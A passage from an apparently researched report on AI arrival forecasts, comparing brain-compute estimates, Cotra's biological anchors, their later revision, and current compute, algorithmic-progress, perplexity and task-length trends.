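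The AI Impacts list of analyses allows a more direct comparison, because it describes the reasoning behind each date. Eleven analyses from 1988 to 2015 relied largely on hardware trends and gave a usable date. Their dates run from 2021 to 2050, with a median of 2037. Five analyses since 2007 used other methods, such as surveys, progress in neuroscience or the time AI research had already taken. Their dates run from 2017 to 2100, with a median of 2050. The classification is this report's own, and the dates use the end of any range and include Waltz's 20 years for software.

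The hardware-based dates are therefore closer together, but not clearly earlier, since five other analyses are too few to establish a difference of 13 years. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the eleven used the same Moore's law data and two were by Bostrom. The agreement still suggests that looking at hardware led people towards dates in the second quarter of the century, whichever brain estimate they preferred.

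### When supercomputers reached each estimate

The hardware half of these forecasts can be checked. The next table compares the forecasts for large machines with the years when supercomputers reached the speeds in those forecasts.

| Operations per second | When a supercomputer passed it | Forecast for a large machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹² | By 1997 | Moravec: 1984, 1988 or the late 1990s |
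| 10¹³ | By the early 2000s | Moravec: before 2010 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | Bostrom: 2004 or 2008 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | None before the event |
| 10¹⁷ | Between 2016 and 2020 | Bostrom: 2015 or 2024 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022 | Modha, and the roadmap's faster trend: 2019 |
| 10¹⁹ | Not by November 2026 | None in the first table |

Bostrom recorded the 1997 and 2005 machines, and Sandberg and Bostrom recorded the 2008 one. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* puts China's Sunway TaihuLight, from 2016, at 0.93 × 10¹⁷, just short of the next mark of 10¹⁷. Japan's Fugaku had passed that mark by 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ according to Carlsmith's report. The date for 10¹⁸ follows from a November 2025 DataCenterNews report that machines built by HPE had led eight half-yearly rankings in a row, starting with the first of them to reach that speed.

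Apart from Moravec's first two attempts, the forecasts for large machines were good. The actual date fell between Bostrom's two dates for 10¹⁴ operations per second, and very probably did for 10¹⁷, while Modha's forecast for speed was three years too early. But prices rose, and Fugaku's $1 billion is ten times what Bostrom's figure for a top machine suggests.

The forecasts for cheap machines were less accurate, with errors in both directions. At the price of the V100 chip in 2020, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That met Moravec's 1988 target for 2030 ten years early, but it was 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil had expected for 2019. At the roadmap's rates for a tenfold improvement, closing Kurzweil's shortfall would take 12 to 21 years (own calculation). His error about hardware prices was thus about as large as the effect of choosing between groups of neurons and single neurons.

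A computer that passes 10¹⁴ operations per second on schedule confirms Bostrom's hardware trend, but it doesn't test the brain estimates, because matching the brain could still take 10¹⁴ operations per second or a thousand times more.

The speed of the top supercomputer has since grown more slowly. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the November record as 2.198 × 10¹⁸, unchanged from the machine's first appearance on the list in June (TOP500, 2026). The record has taken an average of 5.4 years to grow tenfold since 2008, and about eight years since Fugaku (own calculation). The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic on machines whose owners submit results, so it leaves out much of the computing now used for AI. But for anyone who needs this kind of machine, assuming finer neural detail now means a longer wait. Going from groups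 of neurons to single neurons raised Bostrom's estimate a thousandfold, an increase that takes 11 years on the roadmap's faster trend and 24 at the recent pace.

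## The brain estimate in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom predicted when a machine would be fast enough to run an AI. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one, so such a machine can exist years before anyone can afford to train the model it would run. In 2020, two researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) revived the comparison with the brain and extended it to training. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to do what the brain does. His colleague Ajeya Cotra then used such estimates as biological anchors, quantities from biology that suggest how much computing AI needs, to forecast when someone could afford that much.

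This also partly answers the old objection about software. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of his findings, Carlsmith notes that training turns computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. An estimate of training compute, the total number of operations needed to train a model, therefore accounts for part of the difficulty that Moravec and Kurzweil had to address with separate arguments.

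### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating a speed that would be enough.

| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's instruction count | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
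| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, learning and all other signalling. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. Processing them at 1 to 100 FLOPs each takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of that range is enough for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary. He was assuming roughly level 4 of the 2008 roadmap, with some allowance for ion channels but none for 10,000 compartments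 per neuron.

Carlsmith left out most of the cell's chemistry because a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can omit or summarize everything else. He accepted that the brain also signals through slow chemical messengers, glia and local electric fields, and that some of this signalling matters. But each kind is slower than ordinary signalling, less precise in space, less common or less clearly relevant to the task, so he didn't expect them to add much to the total.

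This argument is a good reason not to count every protein, but it doesn't show how complicated a rule the neuron uses to turn its inputs into its output. Researchers can't reliably measure that rule in a living animal. Carlsmith cites Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a deep neural network to imitate one detailed neuron model. If imitating every neuron required a network like theirs, matching the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that less computation would be enough, and Carlsmith found the case for lower figures more persuasive than the case for higher ones.

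The other methods are rougher. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started from a program that classifies an image in 10⁹ FLOPs. People recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess what share of the brain does a comparable job, and how much more computing the program would need to be as good as a person. His guesses, which he called "very made-up", were 0.01% to 0.1% for the share and a factor of 100 for the extra computing. They give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

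The limit method applies the Landauer limit to the brain's 20 watts, which are enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, though the limit would not apply to reversible operations. The communication method gives two different answers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's internal traffic looked no greater than that of a V100 chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts found a ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS in eight supercomputers and applied it to its figures for the brain's communication, which gives at least a hundred times more.

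Carlsmith based his judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough on these estimates. His mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ matches that of the AI forecasts published since 1988. Another fifteen years of neuroscience had improved the arguments for this range but not narrowed it.

### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She put most of the forecast's weight on three neural network anchors, which she derived in four steps, starting from Carlsmith's work.

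1. The brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that the AI model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Strictly, the figure is per subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second.
2. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that play roughly the role of synaptic weights. Typical networks use each parameter for 1 to 100 FLOPs per pass, and Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 passes per second would match human speech and reaction times. She settled on about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, which makes 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
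3. Larger models need more training examples. From experience with existing networks, she assumed that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8.
4. Each example lasts for what she called the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

Multiplying these together gives

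**training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8,**

where F is the model's FLOPs per subjective second, H the horizon in seconds, P the number of parameters and K a constant from the scaling data. With a horizon of about nine hours, for example, each training example costs 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Cotra's median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴, which implies about 10¹⁴ examples (own calculation).

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that must learn to pick up new skills over months might need a horizon of years. Most useful work probably involves a mixture of horizons. In one of her models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, but a share of 20%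 gives 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long (own calculation). She therefore split the range from one second to 32 years into short, medium and long horizons, each covering a factor of 1,000.

Of the three remaining anchors, the *lifetime anchor* is the computing that a brain does while a child grows into a productive adult, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models learned much more slowly than people. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had practised the game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. The *genome anchor* keeps the brain's computing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, with a horizon of years. The *evolution anchor* covers all the computing in all nervous systems since the first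 neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOPs.

The last column of this table shows what happens to each median if the estimate of the human brain's speed rises tenfold (own calculation).

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOPs) | Weight | Effect of a tenfold faster brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
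| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | × 10 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | × 63 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | × 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | × 63 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | × 63 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | None |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% | Not estimated |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She distrusted the lifetime anchor because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOPs and discounted anything below 10²⁷, which raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ in the table.

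She argued against the genome anchor with a calculation about mice, whose genome is as long as ours. If genome size determined how much computation learning to learn takes, a lab could have spent about $2.25 million to train a model that picks up new games as well as a mouse-sized brain might. Nobody had done so, despite various attempts. She treated the long horizon as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less computation, would work. As a check on the whole framework, she noted that it implied the models of 2020 were much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her.

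### The date, and how much the brain estimate moves it

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by projecting three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarizes. The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run grows quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

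The medium-horizon anchor can be used to calculate how far a different brain estimate would move the 2052 median, because the median falls within that anchor's range (own calculation).

1. If the brain is ten times faster, the model needs ten times the FLOPs per second and ten times the parameters. The extra parameters need 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times the examples. Training compute rises 63-fold, or by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Cotra herself rounds this to about two.
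2. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s. After that it grows only with the economy, at about 3% a year.
3. By 2050, then, cheaper hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, algorithms 0.33 to 0.5, and spending 0.04. Together these make 0.78 to 0.94 doublings a year, so a tenfold gain takes 3.5 to 4.3 years.
4. The delay is 1.8 times this, or 6 to 8 years.

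A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date in Cotra's forecast by nearly two decades, compared with exactly one in older forecasts such as Moravec's, because a bigger model also needs more data. This holds at least for the 65% of the weight that rests on neural networks. Going from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top would move the date by 25 to 31 years.

The gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors is even larger, at 17 orders of magnitude (10²⁴ to 10⁴¹), and would take 60 to 73 years to cross at the same pace. With Cotra's adjusted medians, the gap is 13 orders of magnitude, or 46 to 56 years. The brain estimate would have to change by a factor of more than a billion to shift a single neural network anchor by 17 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

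A rough division of the variance also suggests that the choice of anchor matters more than the estimate of the brain's speed. With Cotra's weights, the medians of the six anchors have a variance of 11.9 in squared orders of magnitude. If Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ were a 90% interval, which he doesn't claim, uncertainty about the brain would add 3.7. The anchor would then account for about three-quarters of the total and the brain's speed for one quarter, leaving out all other uncertainties (own calculation).

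The choice of anchor replaced the choice of neural level as the main uncertainty in the forecast, but only because Carlsmith had already argued for a fairly coarse level. If AI required the roadmap's corrected level 5, at 10²¹ FLOP/s, the medium-horizon median would rise from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOPs. That is about twenty thousand times the evolution anchor, and it would delay the forecast date by about 40 years even if hardware prices kept falling (own calculation). Carlsmith gave a probability of less than 10% to needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, so such cases have little effect on the median.

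The anchors also differ in how much past computation they count as the brain's training, a question that early forecasters hardly discussed and that more neuroscience wouldn't settle. Because of this, estimates based on a lifetime and on evolutionary history can differ by 17 orders of magnitude even when they use the same model of a neuron.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He treated Cotra's forecast as a repeat of Moravec's and argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to what the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but that was no reason to expect AI once computers could draw 20 watts. Counting FLOPs has the same problem, even though it sounds more relevant. A forecaster can't convert the brain's computing into an AI's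 without knowing how efficient the AI's algorithms will be, and nobody knows that before the algorithms are found. Yudkowsky also expected the builders of such an AI to use methods unlike those of 2020, which would make an estimate for 2020 algorithms irrelevant.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had asked when one enormous training run would become affordable, on the view that such a run would probably produce AI if nothing cleverer did so first. She hadn't predicted that anyone would build AI that way. Epoch AI likewise describes the method as unusually brute-force and the date it gives as a possible "soft upper bound".

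That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of the median. If brute force becomes affordable in 2052 and researchers may well find a better method sooner, the best guess for AI should be earlier than 2052. Cotra thought the model gave too low a probability of AI by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other paths by then. But she also thought it gave too high a probability for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and she kept a median of about 2050.

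Readers of the essay argued over whether forecasts should rely so heavily on computing. Carl Shulman pointed out that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few, so computing was the largest source of change and the best one to model. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered that constant labour doesn't mean constant algorithms. She suggested that no amount of computing would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3.

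Christiano offered some evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the computing. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost far less than a thousandth as much, so by that measure hardware mattered more. But when he asked what it would take to reach the strength of 2015 programs, software looked far more important, because the old algorithms barely improve when given that much computing.

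The chess results support part of Yudkowsky's case. An estimate of required compute is meaningful only for an algorithm that can use that much, and Cotra's estimate of about 10³⁴ depends on her assumption that the networks of 2020 would keep improving over eleven more orders of magnitude. Another reader, Mark Xu, thought this did little harm in practice, since researchers tend to find a new algorithm when an old one stops benefiting from more compute. Kosoy replied that this might justify using the brain as an upper limit on what AI needs, but not the neural network anchors, which extrapolate one particular kind of algorithm. Her objection seems logically right, but its effect on the forecast depended on whether neural networks kept improving with more compute, which nobody could know in 2021.

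### What happened to the forecast

People who reran the model soon got very different dates. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) placed the most likely arrival of transformative AI between 2025 and 2040. Cotra moved her median to 2040 the same year. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043.

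Forecasts from a tournament moved the median date later, from about 2050 to about 2090. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but took the trends in hardware, spending and algorithms from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. The 40-year delay involved no change to the brain estimate or the anchors, and it is as large as the effect of going from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to the roadmap's level 5.

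By February 2026, when Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it was clear that the superforecasters had been far too cautious and Cotra too cautious. Most of the dates under discussion by then fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander used a comparison by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. The crucial quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold.

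Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close to what happened. She made a small error by not accounting for companies training models for longer. Her large error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. This alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of her underestimate of growth, measured in orders of magnitude (own calculation).

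Cotra had said that she had researched this input least. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much less computing it took each year to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can do yet. Her adjustment explains a little under a third of the error about algorithms, and the rest comes from the source (own calculation). Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

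The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs in 2020, so the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that distance by 2040, and growth of 10.7-fold by 2031 (own calculation). Crox got a similar answer, 2030, when he put the new figures into Davidson's model. To change the date as much by lowering the brain estimate, Cotra would have had to cut it almost a thousandfold. The 3.6 figure appears to describe the early years of her forecast, since her long-run inputs multiply to only about 2.5 a year, and to less than 2 once spending reaches its limit. Her 2052 date depends on that slowdown as well as on the error about algorithms.

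None of this tests the brain estimate. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, requiring a hundred times more or less compute would move the date by only two years, and there is so far no agreed date for the arrival of transformative AI. Alexander thinks the anchors held up well, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out and the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average, so removing the others barely changes the result.

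He also considers the horizon of seconds ruled out, because the evaluation group METR had found AI systems completing tasks that take people hours, yet those systems had not transformed the world. However, METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, can still complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports her short horizon, to which she gave 20%, and the researchers who had told her that predicting what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training.

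*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) holds that Yudkowsky was right about both the method and the date. Averaging several estimates reduces error only if the process behind them is sound, and nematodes, whose nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved, make up more than 90% of the evolution anchor. On this view, including such a figure gives readers reason to doubt the analyst's other estimates. The critique also points out that a forecast of training compute leaves out test-time compute, the practice of letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which produced large gains from about 2024.

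The complaint about nematodes is fair, but it doesn't explain the error in the date, because the evolution anchor had a weight of only 10% and made the forecast later by a few years at most. A commenter objected that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, and Alexander thinks it is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He does grant Yudkowsky's argument that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers, unwilling to wait until the 2050s, would invent something else. Deep learning did succeed quickly, along the fairly smooth trends that Cotra had counted on.

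Hobbhahn had identified the weakness in 2022. Cotra used wide probability distributions for the brain's speed, the horizon and the anchors, which allowed the brain estimate to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But she used single values for the halving times for prices and algorithms, so her model did not allow for any error in how fast algorithms improve. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

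## What the early sensitivity means for forecasts based on compute today

In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a tenfold mistake about the computing required moved the date by 3.7 or 6.4 years. The compute used to train the leading AI models now grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the same mistake moves the date by much less. But most of that growth comes from rising budgets, which can't keep rising this fast for long.

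### Years per order of magnitude

The compute, cost and chip figures in the next table come from *Trends in AI*, which the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The figures for algorithms come from three studies that Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) review in *GATE*, a model of AI's effect on the economy. The conversions to years are this report's own calculations.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years per factor of ten |
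| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for training leading language models | 5× | 1.4 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.7× to 2.8× | 4.4 to 2.2 |
| Speed per dollar in the 2008 roadmap | 1.4× to 1.9× | 6.4 to 3.7 |

The figure for training compute is fairly secure, since Epoch AI gives 4× to 6× as its 90% interval.

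Chip performance per dollar takes 5.8 years to grow tenfold, which is near the slow end of the roadmap's range and no faster than the early forecasters assumed. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. The early formula held the budget fixed, but budgets have since grown, and rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute (own calculation).

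Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these rates to measure. Cotra assumed that the compute needed halves every 16 months, but later studies put the halving time at about nine months for image classifiers and eight for language models. Erdil and colleagues settle on roughly a year, but they distrust any single figure, partly because an innovation might halve the compute for a small model and cut it tenfold for a very large one. Some methods also make it easy to reproduce what an existing model can do but hardly help anyone build a better one.

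The result also depends on what counts as equal performance. The eight-month figure comes from comparing how well models predict text, which leaves out anything they learn later through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards them for completing tasks. Another Epoch AI method uses a capability index built from many benchmarks to estimate how much of the rise in scores comes from extra training compute and how much from better software. Epoch AI reports that the top score on that index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, an acceleration that roughly coincides with the labs' turn to reinforcement learning. A measure that includes this stage would therefore probably show faster algorithmic progress in recent years than one based on predicting text.

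If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms double what a given amount of it can achieve each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a similar rate of 10.7-fold. At this pace, each order of magnitude in a forecast's compute requirement corresponds to about one year.

### What a thousandfold disagreement is worth

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI needs a thousand times as much computing as another does. The table shows how many years apart their predicted arrival dates would be (own calculation).

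| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years between the dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 roadmap: speed per dollar | 1.4× to 1.9× | 11 to 19 |
| Today: training compute 5×, algorithms 2× | 10× | 3 |
| Training compute only as fast as chip sales, algorithms 2× | 5× | 4.3 |
| Budgets flat: chips 1.49×, algorithms 2× | 3× | 6.3 |
| Budgets and algorithms flat: chips 1.49× | 1.49× | 17 |

Disagreements about the brain's speed can shift forecasts by more than the table suggests. In Cotra's neural network anchors, assuming the brain computes a thousand times faster raises the estimated training compute by 5.4 orders of magnitude, because the larger model also needs more data. Compute would take a little over five years to grow that much at today's pace, or about 20 years at the pace her model assumed for the middle of the century (own calculation).

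At least two things could soon slow the growth in training compute. Companies have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, a length beyond which it no longer makes economic sense to extend them. Epoch AI says longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, though its growth rates since 2020 imply only about a fifth (own calculation). Companies could make up for this by using more chips, but chip supply is the second limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI computing by taking a larger share of it. Once their share is large, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on total chip production. The industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

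A slowdown would most delay the forecasts that require the most compute. Suppose that at the end of 2026 one forecaster expects AI after a hundredfold increase in effective compute and another after a hundred-thousandfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, their dates are late 2028 and late 2031. If budgets stop growing at the end of 2028, the first date doesn't change, but the second moves to early 2035 (own calculation). The early forecasts were also vulnerable to a slowdown when they assumed the most demanding levels of neural detail.

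### A forecast that still uses the brain

*GATE* models the economy as a set of tasks that AI takes over as effective compute rises. Its central assumption is how much training compute AI needs to do all of them, set by default to 10³⁶·⁵ FLOPs. Erdil and colleagues took this figure from Cotra's report, call it highly uncertain, and let users choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Crossing that range would take eight years at today's growth, or 17 years with flat budgets (own calculation).

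At the beginning of 2025, *GATE*'s starting point, the largest training run was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 10.8 orders of magnitude short of the model's default requirement. By default, *GATE* lets a 100,000-fold increase in test-time compute replace about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, which leaves a gap of 8.3. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that *GATE*'s median inputs give artificial general intelligence in 2034. That date fits growth of a little under one order of magnitude a year (own calculation).

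The estimate of the brain's speed also directly affects how much computing a trained AI is assumed to need. Erdil and colleagues assume that the hardest tasks need about as much computing as a brain performs. They start from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 3 × 10²² FLOPs a year, and raise it to 10²⁴ because the brain is so efficient. They put the compute available for running AI in early 2025 at about 10²⁸ FLOPs a year. Even with a sufficiently capable model, the world could then have run only 10,000 AI workers on the hardest tasks, compared with 3.6 billion human workers. In this part of the model, raising the brain estimate tenfold would cut the initial number of AI workers to 1,000 (own calculation), much as a higher estimate could mean fewer emulations in Sandberg's Monte Carlo model.

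Carlsmith's estimate appears in a third place. Erdil and colleagues consider several rough arguments about how much algorithms could still improve. One compares Davidson's estimate for training an AI, 10³⁶ FLOPs, with the 10²⁴ FLOPs behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, which rests on Carlsmith's figure. A user who varies the training requirement, the runtime requirement and the limit on algorithms separately may therefore think these uncertainties are independent, but a single error about the brain would affect all three.

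*GATE* also includes a physical limit on computing. Erdil and colleagues assume conventional chips at their maximum efficiency, using energy equal to 1% of the heat that the Earth gives off in a year. This allows 2 × 10³⁸ FLOPs a year, or about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough to run about six emulations in real time at the roadmap's level 9, but less than a trillionth of one at level 10, which models single molecules (own calculation). Faster growth in spending reduces the number of years that most disagreements about the brain add to a forecast, but it can't bring a model of single molecules within this limit.

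### Requirements based on predicting text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates the compute requirement without reference to the brain. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know for certain what a person will write next. The closer a model's loss is to the minimum possible, the more of its writing a judge must read to tell it from a person's. The Direct Approach calculates how much training would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper.

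The choice of text length then affects the forecast in much the same way as the level of neural detail. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the distance from the floor is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.154. Making the text ten times longer requires a distance ten times smaller, which takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 10⁶·⁵, times as much compute (own calculation). That factor is slightly larger than the gap between the roadmap's corrected figures for spiking neurons and for the metabolome. Compute would take six or seven years to grow that much at today's rate, and would have taken 24 to 42 years on the roadmap's trends.

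A dispute in late 2026 about how to limit AI development is also relevant to this method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) agreed that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

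Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with its own loss curve and several objections. The most important for forecasting is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which the best score rises 14 points a year, the difference is about a year and a half of progress (own calculation). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but scored only 137, according to the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

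Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so the Direct Approach still has some use despite the objection. But a requirement stated as a loss is probably too high, and increasingly so as other training improves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predict text equally well, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' closed models.

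Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, forecasts that assume loss must fall further first are mistaken. They also point out that developers can manipulate perplexity. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. This matters little for forecasts until labs have a reason to hide their progress, which a limit based on perplexity would give them. A limit would also weaken the link between loss and capability if, as Kaplan fears, it pushed labs towards more reinforcement learning.

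Pachocki himself lists the unknown loss floor as a difficulty. It is a serious one for the Direct Approach, which uses the distance between a model's loss and that floor. When the distance is small, a small error in estimating the floor can greatly change the calculated compute requirement.

### Task length in place of the brain

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length, measured in that human time, at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of this length at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

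Extrapolating such a trend requires no biological figure and, in its simplest form, no estimate of compute. Greenblatt assumed a doubling every 170 days and found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability after about four more years. A forecaster who thought ten-month tasks were necessary would add a year and a half. A thousandfold disagreement about the required task length shifts the forecast by 5.7 years at the historical rate and 3.7 at the 2025 rate (own calculation). Compute still matters indirectly, because the trend depends on whatever has been improving the models. Greenblatt was reluctant to extrapolate across four years partly because he expected compute to be growing more slowly by the end of that period.

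The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, combines task lengths with compute. Its main milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The forecaster chooses a task length that would be enough for this milestone, and the model calculates the effective compute needed to reach that length. The model also allows for slower growth in computing and for AI speeding up AI research. The project's forecasters think benchmark trends are now better evidence about the compute required than any comparison with the brain.

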